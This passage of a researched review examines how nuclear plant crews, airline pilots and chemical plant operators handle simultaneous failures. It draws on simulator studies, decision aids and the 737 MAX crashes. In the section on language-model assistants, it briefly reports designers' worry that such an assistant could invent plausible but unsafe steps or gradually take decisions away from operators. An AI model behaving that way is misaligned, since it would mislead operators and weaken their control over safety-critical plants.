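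Some crews followed instructions literally even when they understood the situation. One crew concluded after about 15 minutes that the reactor was leaking but did not switch procedures. About 15 minutes later, its supervisor decided to switch, but first wanted to let the plant drift outside its safety margin so that the plant would meet the written condition for switching. This resembles the waiting that Roth and colleagues saw more than a decade earlier, although only a single crew did it here.

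Departing from the procedure did not guarantee success either. An operator in another crew went outside the procedure and tried to fine-tune the reactor's pressure with the spray, while the rest of the crew had little idea what he was doing. He matched the pressure to a target that had already changed, and the crew failed the task. This suggests to me that operators need to know the purpose of each step, so they can tell when the readings satisfy its wording but the purpose has not been achieved.

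### Four crews in the United States

A follow-up study used a US plant's simulator and only four crews. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) presents the study's results alongside those from Halden.

In the first scenario, the plant lost its main feedwater and three of its four backup pumps. The fourth seemed to deliver full flow, but a valve in the wrong position diverted the water, so none of it reached the steam generators. The control room had no indicator for the valve's position, and the plant computer gave no warning because it used the false flow reading. All four crews still started bleed and feed within the 45 minutes allowed.

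Then, as soon as a crew restored water to a steam generator, a tube burst in it. The incoming water could hide the rise in level caused by the leak, and there was no radiation signal at first. Three of the four crews failed to isolate the steam generator and control its pressure before a relief valve opened. In a separate scenario with a burst tube but no complications, all three crews tested succeeded. But they had two to three hours to act, compared with about 40 minutes in the hard version, so the difference reflects time as well as complexity.

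In the hardest scenario, an electrical panel failed, which set off many alarms and forced the crew to control several systems by hand. After the reactor shut down, the large pumps that circulate its water lost the cooling for their seals. The crew had to stop these pumps within a minute of recognising the loss and start another pump before the seals overheated. All four crews failed to do this. The two faults were unrelated, but the first kept the crews too busy to notice the second.

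None of the four crews that faced the false flow reading failed, which suggests that crews can manage a masked failure when they have enough time. But with so few crews, the true failure rate could still be as high as 60 percent.

### How far to trust the failure rates

The Halden researchers based some time limits on what trainers expected rather than on when the plant would suffer damage, so the results don't mean that half of all crews would fail in a real double emergency. Every crew eventually isolated the burst tube. All seven crews that let the steam generators run dry started bleed and feed within the next 25 minutes, the study's rough estimate of the time before core damage, though one had only a minute left.

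The researchers also chose combinations of malfunctions that are very unlikely in practice because they wanted to see crews struggle. The failure rates apply to these difficult cases, not to emergencies in general.

The crews were also smaller than normal, with a supervisor and two operators each. A real emergency would usually involve at least one more operator in the control room and others out in the plant. In the feedwater emergency, the person who would normally watch the levels also had to do a missing colleague's work. The crews were just as small in the base scenario, so crew size can't account for the whole difference between the scenarios, but a missing person probably matters more when the crew has two problems to handle.

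On the other hand, these crews expected trouble, as simulator crews generally do, so it is hard to say whether crews in a real plant would do better or worse overall.

Sampling error is large as well. For 7 failures among 14 crews, the exact 95 percent interval is 23 to 77 percent, and for 7 among 10 it is 35 to 93 percent. These intervals also assume that the crews are representative, but the Halden crews all came from one plant and had similar training. The comparisons between scenarios are more dependable than the rates because the same crews took part in both scenarios. Neither study compared crews with and without a decision aid, though other simulator trials have.

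### Predicting which crews will fail

Nuclear plants can't wait for accidents to learn how often crews fail, so they use human reliability analysis. An analyst describes a task, considers influences such as time, training and instrument quality, and estimates the probability that the crew will fail. A wider risk assessment combines this estimate with the probabilities of equipment failures.

Suppose a plant loses all its feedwater once in 100 years, and an analyst puts the chance that the crew responds too late at 1 in 100. The combination should occur once in 10,000 years. If crews actually respond too late half the time, it will occur once in 200 years. An error in the estimate of crew response can therefore make the result badly wrong, even if the analyst has estimated pump failures carefully.

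Different methods of human reliability analysis (HRA) can give different answers for the same task. Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009) explain in *International HRA Empirical Study*, the report on the pilot phase, that the NRC's staff were directed to examine these differences and consider whether the agency could adopt a single method. The Halden study was meant to supply evidence for that work. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted the crews' performance without seeing the results, and the staff who analysed that performance did not see the predictions.

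Predicted failure probabilities for the same burst-tube task typically differed by up to a factor of 100, even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest. Those for the feedwater tasks differed by about a factor of ten. Many predictions for the hardest tasks were too low to fit the results. Most predictions for the easier tasks fit, but there were so few crews and almost no failures, so a very wide range of predictions would also have fit.

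One team, using a method called ASEP, predicted that crews had a 3.7 percent chance of failing to isolate the burst tube in time in the complex scenario. If that were correct, seven or more of 14 crews would fail in about one in four million studies. The team predicted 2.7 percent for the base scenario, so it expected little difference between the two. It predicted 2.5 percent for the leaking valve with the false indicator, where every crew failed.

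The strict time limits don't explain these misses, because the analysts knew the limits when they made their predictions. Selection could explain a little, because the researchers ranked tasks as hard partly based on how many crews had failed them, and predictions for tasks picked this way tend to look too low even if the method is sound. But this effect is far too small to account for a one-in-four-million result.

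A more likely cause is the assumption that a crew will diagnose the problem correctly once it has entered the emergency procedures. The ASEP team assumed this, so it estimated only the chance of mistakes in carrying out the steps. In the complex scenario, most of the difficulty was in working out what was happening while following those steps. The same team included diagnosis when it analysed the feedwater emergency, and it identified the crews' problems much better. Some of that improvement may have come from having already seen the results for the burst tube.

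The methods were sometimes too optimistic, but many overestimated the chance that crews who let the steam generators run dry would also fail in the next 25 minutes. Once the generators were dry, the trend displays showed flat lines at different levels, which made it much clearer that the gauges were broken. Analysts often assume instead that one failure makes another more likely. The ASEP team predicted a 31 percent failure rate for this task, and none of the seven crews failed. This is weaker evidence against the method than the burst-tube result, because at that rate all seven crews would still succeed about 7 percent of the time.

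In the US study, nine teams made predictions, and they again tended to underestimate the difficulty of the hardest tasks. ASEP was the only method that did not underestimate how often crews would fail to protect the pump seals. But ASEP had done very badly at Halden a few years earlier, so it is unlikely to be inherently the best method, and the way analysts treat diagnosis may matter more than which method they choose.

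## Flight simulator studies of surprise and abnormal events

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but they often know what is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether skills learned this way still work when an emergency looks different from the ones practised. They gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots three emergencies in a realistic simulator: a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) near the ground.

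*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots in a study responded correctly when emergencies matched their training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. They also took longer to respond, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*.

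These pilots could all perform the recoveries, so they probably had difficulty recognising when to use them. But an unfamiliar version of an emergency may also be harder to fly. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a 2025 experiment with trainee pilots, has the same problem. The trainees flew better and felt less anxious in a familiar single-engine scenario than in a less familiar twin-engine one, but the twin-engine scenario also gave them more to do.

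### The same stall, expected and unexpected

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) gave 20 pilots exactly the same stall twice. The pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, first practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls.

For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots that the aircraft would stall as they crossed a landmark. For the unexpected one, they pretended to begin a new part of the experiment about illusions of motion. Shortly before the landmark, they asked the pilot to rate his motion sickness on a scale next to the throttle levers. While he was looking away, a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. The order of the two stalls varied between pilots.

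The researchers checked four parts of the standard recovery. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, for which 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large.

| Part of the recovery | Expected stall | Unexpected stall | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
| Lowered the nose promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
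| Used the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

On average, pilots got 2.3 of the four parts right when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they didn't. Fourteen pilots did worse when surprised, and none did better. Still, every pilot recovered without exceeding the aircraft's critical limits, and surprise added only about 190 feet to an average height loss of 1,500 feet.

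The pilots' ratings of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, but their anxiety did not rise significantly. Their heart rates increased by about 14 beats a minute in both stalls. Surprise can therefore disrupt a practised procedure without much extra stress.

Some of the difference may come from the distraction. Pilots took 4.1 seconds to react to the unexpected stall, compared with 2.0 seconds for the expected one, and the simulated aircraft tended to drop a wing if the stall continued. A pilot who reacted late might have had to level the wings and lower the nose at the same time, which counted as a failure on the second part. But several pilots thought the distraction was realistic, so the result is still relevant to real flights.

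This experiment had only one fault, but the surprised pilots had to give up one idea of what was happening before they could act on another, as operators facing simultaneous failures must also do. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" and "had to switch".

As in other simulator studies, the pilots knew that something could fail, and they had practised stalls earlier in the same session. Surprise could therefore have a larger effect on real flights. Simulator tests can also leave out the confusing parts of a failure, as Boeing's tests for the 737 MAX left out some of the alerts.

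### Checklists written for one problem

In a 2005 NASA report, *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian, Barshi and Dismukes argue that crews handle practised single failures better than combined ones. Checklists add to the difficulty because they rarely specify which of two to run first. In *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (2003), the same researchers noted that procedures generally deal with individual aircraft systems rather than the whole situation, and that crews practise them twice a year or less.

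Part of this work relied on incident reports. Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and abnormal situations*, found many complications in reports that crews had voluntarily submitted to a NASA database. Like accident files, such reports may over-represent emergencies that went badly. Combined failures are also inherently harder to handle, so worse results don't prove that checklists or lack of practice caused them.

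A simulator trial by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration shows how a checklist for one failure can leave out the consequences of that failure. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, describes the trial, in which 18 crews from five airlines lost both engine-driven generators in a Boeing 737-800. The backup generator was already out of service, and the battery would power the main instruments for at least 30 minutes.

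About 30 warning lights could come on. The crews lost the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the weather radar and the displays on the right side of the cockpit, so the pilot on the left had to fly by hand for the rest of the flight. Other systems stopped working later, seemingly at random, and the main checklist covered none of these secondary problems.

Most crews said they expected trouble with cabin pressure, but it was normal when they first checked the panel. Later, the air-conditioning units that supplied the cabin air shut down, and all but one crew lost pressure. Crews that tried to fix it generally knew to control the pressure by hand but did not realize they first had to restart an air-conditioning unit. No crew restarted one, and none opened a checklist for the problem.

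Similarly, the Halden crews checked for radiation, found none and moved on. A normal reading early in an emergency doesn't rule out a failure that develops ten minutes later. In a real aircraft, however, the pilots would probably have noticed the problem sooner through their ears.

### Flying with one pilot or two

The trial also varied the size of the crew. In six runs, both pilots were in the cockpit throughout. In another six, one pilot was resting, unable to see or hear the flight, and returned two minutes after the other called for help. In the last six, one pilot flew alone.

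The failure raised the flying pilot's average workload on the NASA-TLX from 36 on a normal flight to 68. Lone pilots averaged 74, compared with 64 and 65 in the other two groups, but with only six runs per group, this difference was not statistically significant. NASA also tested five other failures, including a fuel leak and false airspeed readings. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018), a magazine summary of the overall results, reports that lone pilots had significantly higher workload across all the failures.

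A resting pilot's absence seems to have mattered more when the autopilot was lost. In failures that left the autopilot working, crews with a resting pilot took about two minutes longer than full crews to start the right checklist, which matches the time the resting pilot needed to return. The gap was almost four minutes after the generator failure, which disabled the autopilot. The failures differed in other ways too, but finding and reading a checklist is plainly harder while flying by hand.

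Lone pilots also chose where to land with less information. All six quickly turned back to Denver, which had thunderstorms and low cloud, without looking for better weather nearby. Three of the six full crews asked air traffic control where the weather was better, and three landed at Grand Junction, the best available airport. With only six in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. In two early runs, the controllers did not mention Grand Junction, although the plan required them to, so more crews might otherwise have gone there.

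A second pilot helped during the approach by telling the flying pilot when the aircraft drifted off course, but every crew's approach was still unstable at some point below 1,000 feet. Almost all crews flew about 20 knots too fast until touchdown. The usual marker for the target speed had failed, and the remaining mark on the display was 20 knots above the landing reference speed. This seems to have led pilots to fly at the wrong speed, much as the false gauges at Halden misled crews about when to act.

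NASA's overall report, as Werfelman quotes it, describes every landing as safe. That seems generous for the landings after the generator failure. One pilot flying alone landed without flaps at 200 knots, above the speed limit for the tyres. He ran off the side of the runway before steering back onto it, as did a crew whose second pilot had been resting. Three pilots landed hard enough to collapse some tyres.

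Pilots made errors in all three arrangements, and lone pilots made more than crews with a resting pilot. When workload got too high, people dropped tasks and left out steps. Experience did not reliably prevent this. In the generator failure, a recently hired first officer was among the best performers, and a captain with many flying hours was the worst.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in 2025 that equivalent safety between one-pilot and two-pilot flights "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). EASA's project examined flights with one pilot throughout and flights with one pilot in the cockpit during cruise. It included simulator experiments and a risk assessment by Rutten, Zon and Roelen, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025).

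AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and having no one to cross-check decisions. Only the last closely matches what NASA tested, because its lone pilots were awake and well. EASA could still allow smaller crews if further research and new cockpit technology can make them safe.

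### Practising without knowing what will fail

If predictable drills leave pilots unprepared for surprises, less predictable drills might help. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch institute TNO tested this with 20 airline pilots in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. Each pilot practised engine failures and rudder failures for about half an hour.

Before each exercise, instructors told ten of the pilots what would fail. These pilots repeated similar versions of one failure before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would fail, and they met the failures in mixed order, with changes in the timing, the wind and the side affected. After the first of each pair of exercises, the instructors explained what had gone wrong and how to respond.

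The final test combined the two faults. The right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust during take-off, which made the aircraft turn and roll to one side. Pilots normally use the rudder to counter this, but later in the flight the rudder lost 80 percent of its effectiveness.

Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. A gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 180 such experiments (Fisher's exact test). Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. At 80 knots, too much power on the good engine could roll the aircraft out of control. As they slowed to that speed, the varied group used 19 percent of full throttle on average and the predictable group used 56 percent, an effect size of about 1.3.

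Neither group had practised the two faults together, so this is encouraging evidence about simultaneous failures. Crews can't rehearse every pair of faults, but practising each fault in several forms may teach them enough about how the aircraft behaves to handle a new pair.

Varied practice probably taught pilots about uneven thrust rather than making them better at handling surprises in general. The varied group was not significantly faster at identifying either fault. In a separate test with a false airspeed reading, that group took an average of 118 seconds to find the problem, compared with 136 for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

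The experiment changed variety and predictability together, so it can't show which mattered more. The test also came soon after the practice, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last for months, as airlines would need. Three pilots in the varied group briefly lost control during practice, which may have taught them something extra, but the difference between the groups remained significant with them excluded.

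### Pausing before acting

Another approach is to teach pilots a short routine to follow after any startling event. One version, COOL, stands for calm down, observe, outline and lead. According to PsyPost's *A mnemonic procedure could improve decision making in pilots* (2020), pilots take a deep breath and relax their shoulders, scan the important flight readings without focusing on the problem yet, work out what is wrong, and then make a plan and act.

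The second step could be particularly useful when there are several faults, because it makes the pilot look at the whole aircraft before settling on one explanation. The researchers tested the routine with 24 airline pilots, and it seemed to improve their decisions.

But pausing to relax can also delay urgent actions, such as lowering the nose in a stall. In *Testing the applicability of a checklist-based startle management method in the simulator*, 12 pilots trained in COOL applied the full routine 90 to 100 percent of the time and rated its usefulness 4 out of 5, but some had trouble putting an immediate threat ahead of the routine.

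A shorter routine, "aviate, breathe, check", puts flying the aircraft first. Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Easy as ABC* because some pilots had found COOL too much extra work. According to *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck*, the routine had no significant effect on flying, stress or mental effort in an experiment with 25 airline pilots, 13 of whom learned it. Pilots used it after sudden upsets more often than pilots in the earlier research had used COOL.

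That does not rule out a useful benefit. With groups of 13 and 12, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 1.2 standard deviations or larger. Most of the effects of surprise in the stall experiment were smaller than that.

Halldale's *First Look* reports that several airline pilots who have used a similar routine at work found it too long, and that they used muscle relaxation and moving back from the controls less than the other steps. It suggests that when a failure requires immediate action, pilots can act first and use the routine afterwards, before making their next decision.

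## Simulator trials of automated and AI support for operators

Operators can prepare for an emergency through varied practice, and a decision aid can help them once it has begun. In nuclear plants this aid is often a computerised procedure. The simplest kind displays the steps that crews used to read from a booklet and keeps track of their place. More automated versions also check the readings that a step mentions, or carry out the step.

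Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, describe mixed results from earlier studies of such automation. In one, procedures with more automation lowered workload compared with paper procedures but left people less aware of what the plant was doing. In another, automation made a reactor shutdown less demanding but did not help when operators reset alarms. A third gave operators a display showing how the automation was working. They understood the situation better and trusted the automation more, but were worse at detecting disturbances in the plant, possibly because they now had to watch the automation as well as the plant.

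### Waiting for consent or going ahead

Watkins and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one, 45 university students with no nuclear experience each played a reactor operator in a crew of three, alongside two researchers following a script. Each crew worked through an adapted 25-step emergency procedure for losing all alternating-current power. In 17 steps they checked a reading or control, in 4 they watched a gauge for changes, and in 4 they operated a control.

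Each student went through the procedure twice, with a different level of automation each time. In one run, the automation evaluated each step and waited for the student to approve or reject its evaluation (management by consent). In the other, it went ahead unless the student overrode it within a set time (management by exception). These are adjacent levels in the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

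The students responded faster when the automation could go ahead without them, taking 7.3 seconds on average compared with 8.8. But their average workload score on the NASA-TLX did not differ significantly, at 25 with the more automated version and 22 with the other. They rated time pressure significantly higher with the more automated version, at 28 compared with 19, perhaps because they had to keep track of how long they had left to object. Brain activity and heart-rate variability also suggested a higher workload with more automation, although several other physiological measures showed no difference.

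The effect varied with the task. Students rated their workload on a scale from 1 to 5 while they worked. With more automation, the rating rose from 1.4 to 1.8 for checks and fell slightly, from 1.6 to 1.5, for gauge-watching. All of these ratings are low, so they hardly show that management by exception overloads people, but they give no sign that it relieves them either.

The faster responses are also hard to interpret. The automation was wrong on two of the checks, but Watkins and colleagues measured only reaction time in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the students who responded faster also let more errors through. The time limit alone could have produced some of the gain if the automation moved on before the slowest students had answered. The earlier veto experiment was also hard to interpret because of its fixed waiting time.

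### What the "dependence" score measures

The other experiment did measure accuracy. Its 31 students used only the version that waited for consent. They had the same 25 steps plus 20 in which they adjusted the plant's power output, as operators might when demand on the grid changes. In those 20 steps, the students had to reject any suggested rate of change above 50 megawatts a minute.

The researchers tried to vary the workload by changing how precisely the automation showed where controls were. A blue box marked the exact gauge or switch in the easy run and a whole cluster of them in the hard run. This made little difference to overall workload, with an average NASA-TLX score of 17 in both runs, although mental demand rose from 24 to 31.

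The automation was wrong on 6 of the 45 steps. Watkins and colleagues report how often the students were right and how much they depended on the automation, which they define as the percentage of steps on which a student followed its recommendation. The table averages the two runs.

| Task | Correct | Automation dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting power | 97% | 97% |
| Checking a reading or control | 94% | 94% |
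| Operating a control | 92% | 74% |
| Watching one gauge for changes | 83% | 47% |
| Noticing low readings on 12 other gauges | 58% | No automated help |

The first two rows match because the dependence formula for those tasks counts a correct rejection of wrong advice as dependence, so it actually measures accuracy. On the 17 checks, two of which came with wrong advice, a student who accepted everything would score 15/17, or 88 percent, while a student who rejected only the wrong advice would score 100 percent and appear to depend on the automation more.

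The accuracy figures are more useful because they put an upper limit on how often wrong advice misled people. The students got about one of the 17 checks wrong on average, so even if every mistake came from accepting wrong advice, they accepted it at most about half the time. For the power adjustments the limit is about a quarter, but students could spot a bad suggestion there just by comparing a number with 50. These limits are compatible with Manzey's experiments, in which 20 and 43 percent of students followed a wrong diagnosis.

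The low figure for gauge-watching seems strange, since this was the main task on which the students most needed help, and Watkins and colleagues call it paradoxical. A likely explanation is that the automation gave its evaluation only after the five-minute watching period had ended. A student who saw the gauge change would already have responded on the panel, which counts as not depending on the automation, whatever she thought of it.

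The researchers also conclude that the students trusted the automation too little. Average trust scores in the first experiment were in the mid-50s on a questionnaire that runs from 12 to 84, while the automation was right about 90 percent of the time. But there is no standard for what score would be appropriate for a 90 percent reliable system, and the trainers had told the students to expect some errors.

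### Spare capacity that nobody used

The last row of the table matters most for simultaneous failures. In both experiments, the students also had to monitor 12 gauges unrelated to the current step and tap any that fell below 20 percent, which happened ten times in each run. A second fault might first appear as a low reading outside the procedure, and in the second experiment the students missed about 42 percent of these low readings.

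The students were not obviously overloaded, since a workload score of 17 is close to the scores of people who have only waited. Those who did well on the main tasks also tended to catch more of the gauges, so they don't seem to have done one job at the expense of the other. Watkins and colleagues suspect that the automation left people under-stimulated, and the recordings of brain activity fit this. A simpler possibility is that the students didn't care much about a side task, whereas licensed operators would know what a falling gauge can mean.

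When an aid frees up operators' attention, they may not turn it to the rest of the plant. Designers who want one crew to supervise several small reactors are counting on operators to do so.

Neither experiment tested how people work out what has gone wrong, and nor did the study by Hughes and colleagues. In a real plant, losing all alternating-current power is a common-cause failure that disables a lot of equipment at once, but the students here dealt with one scripted step at a time. The automation made errors, but no second plant fault made them harder to recognise.

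### An AI assistant in a chemical plant

The formaldehyde plant simulator at the Politecnico di Torino allowed more realistic problems. The alarm flood experiment described earlier also tested an AI assistant. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided the 92 participants into four groups. The first had paper procedures and alarms that all looked alike. The second had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority. The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same support as the third, plus AI recommendations.

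The assistant combined a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its actions. It was not a language model. It detected a fault early, described the likely consequences and listed a shortened set of steps for the current situation. Participants could follow these steps, open the full procedure on the same screen or do both.

Everyone faced three emergencies in the same order:

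- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, so the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed. The backup started slowly, and the participant had to slow a pump to keep up the pressure in the meantime.
- A temperature controller failed, and so did the manual control for the cooling water. This was the emergency with the alarm flood, in which the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating.

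The third and fourth groups differed only in whether they had the AI assistant, so comparing them shows what it added. Amazu and colleagues made this comparison in their 2025 analysis, using data from 87 of the participants, including 21 in each of these two groups.

| | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Two cooling controls fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | No significant difference |
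| Time to restore pressure | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | Does not apply |
| Number of alarms set off | Fewer with AI | Fewer with AI | No significant difference |
| Share of participants who failed | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The gains in speed were statistically significant. In the nitrogen emergency, the AI group also set the pump more accurately. But in the emergency with two failures, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms, which matters little when the reactor is heating up.

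The experiment can't establish that the assistant works for single faults but not for double ones. The double failure also came with an alarm flood and a different goal, and it was always last, when people may have been tired. The groups were also small, with 21 people in each, so the comparison would probably detect a difference in failures only if it was very large, such as 70 percent failing in one group and 30 percent in the other.

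Prioritising the alarms was the only change that significantly affected how many participants failed. During the flood, fewer failed with prioritised alarms than with alarms that all looked alike (p = 0.034). This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the researchers compared these two groups in 31 tests and would expect one or two significant results by chance.

The assistant's effect on workload is less clear. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX after each emergency, but the 2024 paper leaves the workload comparison to later analysis. It compares the groups only on their ratings of how well the alarms and procedures supported them, and adding the assistant to the on-screen procedures made no significant difference to those ratings.

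### Advice that people missed or abandoned

Observers' notes partly explain why the assistant did not help more. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several participants did not immediately notice that the assistant had made a suggestion. Others skipped essential steps while following one. Many preferred the full procedures and turned to the assistant only when they realised they had no time to read them.

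Some participants tried to follow the assistant and the full procedure together. The two overlapped but did not match line for line, and participants who thought they had found a conflict tended to stop using the assistant. Operators facing two faults would be especially likely to encounter such apparent conflicts, because a procedure written for one alarm can easily differ from advice adapted to the whole situation. They would need some way to tell whether the assistant had left out a step on purpose.

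Participants did not follow human advice either. During the alarm flood, a supervisor advised them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms.

The way the researchers measured awareness may have made the assistant look more helpful than it was. They questioned participants during each emergency and asked the AI group what the suggestion was about, sometimes as early as the second minute. Most other participants got their first question around the sixth. Asking about the suggestion gave anyone who had overlooked it a useful hint, which they would not get in a real control room.

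Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the assistant's suggestions until an operator asks for them, so that people use their own judgement first. This would probably reduce automation bias, as making participants think before seeing the advice did in Buçinca's study. But in the two simpler emergencies the assistant helped mainly by making people faster, and an operator who does not yet know about a fault has no reason to ask. A compromise would be to announce the fault immediately and hold back the recommended action.

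The same choice arises in the cockpit. The European HAIKU project has worked on an assistant for pilots who have just been startled. A startled pilot seems unlikely to look for advice, but also has trouble noticing when advice is wrong. The icing experiment showed this difficulty in pilots who were busy but not startled.

The Torino experiment provides little evidence about that danger because its published design includes no deliberately wrong recommendations. It tested two simultaneous failures, and the nuclear experiments tested wrong advice, but none of these experiments tested both together.

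### Predicting who will get it wrong

An assistant might also offer more help to people who seem to be struggling. Amazu and colleagues looked for signs of this in the records that a plant's control system already keeps, which would spare operators from wearing eye-trackers or electrodes. The possible signs included how quickly participants reacted, how many alarms they silenced or acknowledged, and how many screens and procedures they opened.

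They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of such measures into a probability:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a measure and each b is a weight estimated from the data. Suppose b₀ is −2 and the only measure is reaction time, with a weight of 0.01 per second. A participant who reacts after 60 seconds has a sum of −1.4 and a 20 percent chance of failing. One who reacts after 180 seconds has a sum of −0.2 and a 45 percent chance.

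The researchers added measures one at a time and kept those that improved the predictions. They also built a Bayesian network, a model that lets the measures influence one another and can still predict when some are missing.

Some of the measures helped predict success or failure. However, several are totals for the whole emergency, such as the number of alarms an operator silenced in 18 minutes, so they are not available in time for a live warning. In the cooling emergency, one candidate measure was the time of the participant's last action before the temperature rose sharply, which already contains part of the outcome. A fair test of live warning would use only the first few minutes of each run.

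Acknowledging many alarms is also hard to interpret. Amazu and colleagues suggest it can be a sign that someone has not recognised the critical one. Yet during the flood, the group with prioritised alarms acknowledged and silenced more alarms than the group without them, and fewer of its members failed. A warning system that treated frequent acknowledging and silencing as a sign of confusion might interrupt the people who were coping best.

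Predictions for trained crews may be no easier. Amazu and colleagues cite work at Halden that used control-system records and speech to classify operators' workload. The best models were right 61 percent of the time, or 72 percent on average when trained on a single operator's data.

### Language models in the nuclear control room

Assistants based on language models are at an earlier stage. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose one for digital control rooms and apply it to a simulator of a gas-cooled reactor. They surround the language model with other programs because they worry that it could invent a plausible but unsafe step or gradually take decisions away from the operators.

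First, a pattern-recognition program identifies the initial fault from 33 plant readings. AutoGraph, a system from 2025, then breaks the written procedure into small actions and links each one to a control on the screen, which restricts the assistant to steps that exist. Meanwhile, ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and attention, simulates the operator to estimate how long she will take and where she might get confused. A language model estimates the probability that she will make an error. Finally, a "safety gate" combines these estimates. If the risk is too high, the assistant may only suggest an action and must wait for her approval.

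There is little evidence that this would help anyone. The only people in AutoGraph's trial were six graduate students, and NuHF-Claw's reported workload scores were calculated rather than measured in operators. ACT-R has a long history in psychology, and simulating an operator is an easy way to find a badly designed menu. But a simulation can't show whether real operators would notice the assistant's advice, understand it or stop trusting it halfway through, which were the problems in Torino.

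Automatic diagnosis introduces errors of its own, although Xiao and colleagues say it eliminates the errors people make when they diagnose faults by hand. A program trained to identify one initial event may be unable to identify two, and a common-cause sensor failure could make some of its 33 readings wrong at the same time. Every later step, including the choice of procedure, depends on the diagnosis.

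The safety gate might not catch such a mistake, because it estimates how likely the operator is to go wrong carrying out the steps. A wrong diagnosis that leads to a short, easy procedure could look safe. If the gate did require her approval, she would be checking a confident diagnosis, as Manzey's students were. A useful trial would give licensed crews two faults at once, with the assistant right about both in some runs and missing one in others. It would compare these crews with crews who had only the procedures.

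## Aviation accidents and near-accidents with many alerts

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both cases, a false reading from a single sensor looked to the pilots like several simultaneous failures. Unlike the simulator crews, they had no reason to expect trouble.

### One sensor, many symptoms

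The sensor measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. The 737 MAX has one sensor on each side of the nose.

When the left angle-of-attack sensor reads too high, a device called the stick shaker vibrates the captain's control column to warn of an approaching stall. The computers also use the angle of attack to correct the measured airspeed and altitude, so the captain's airspeed and altitude readings become wrong too. Two more alerts then appear because the left and right instruments disagree. A light for the system that makes the controls feel heavier at high speed can also come on.

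The false reading could also activate the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor's reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser (the tailplane) to push the nose down.

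Pilots could stop this and tilt the stabiliser back by pressing the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches, so a faulty sensor could keep triggering it for the rest of the flight. To end it, they had to flip two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. The checklist for a runaway stabiliser included these steps.

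This was a common-cause failure, and some of its symptoms had their own checklists. The best clue would have been an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but that alert did not work on the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in Indonesia. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS.

### Three flights with the same fault

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations because Boeing is an American company. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares the two crashes with a flight the Lion Air aircraft made the day before its crash.

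| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| People in the cockpit | Two pilots and an off-duty pilot | Two pilots | Two pilots |
| Use of the cutout switches | After several MCAS activations | Never | After the second activation |
| Outcome | Landed at its destination | Crashed after 11 minutes | Crashed after 6 minutes |

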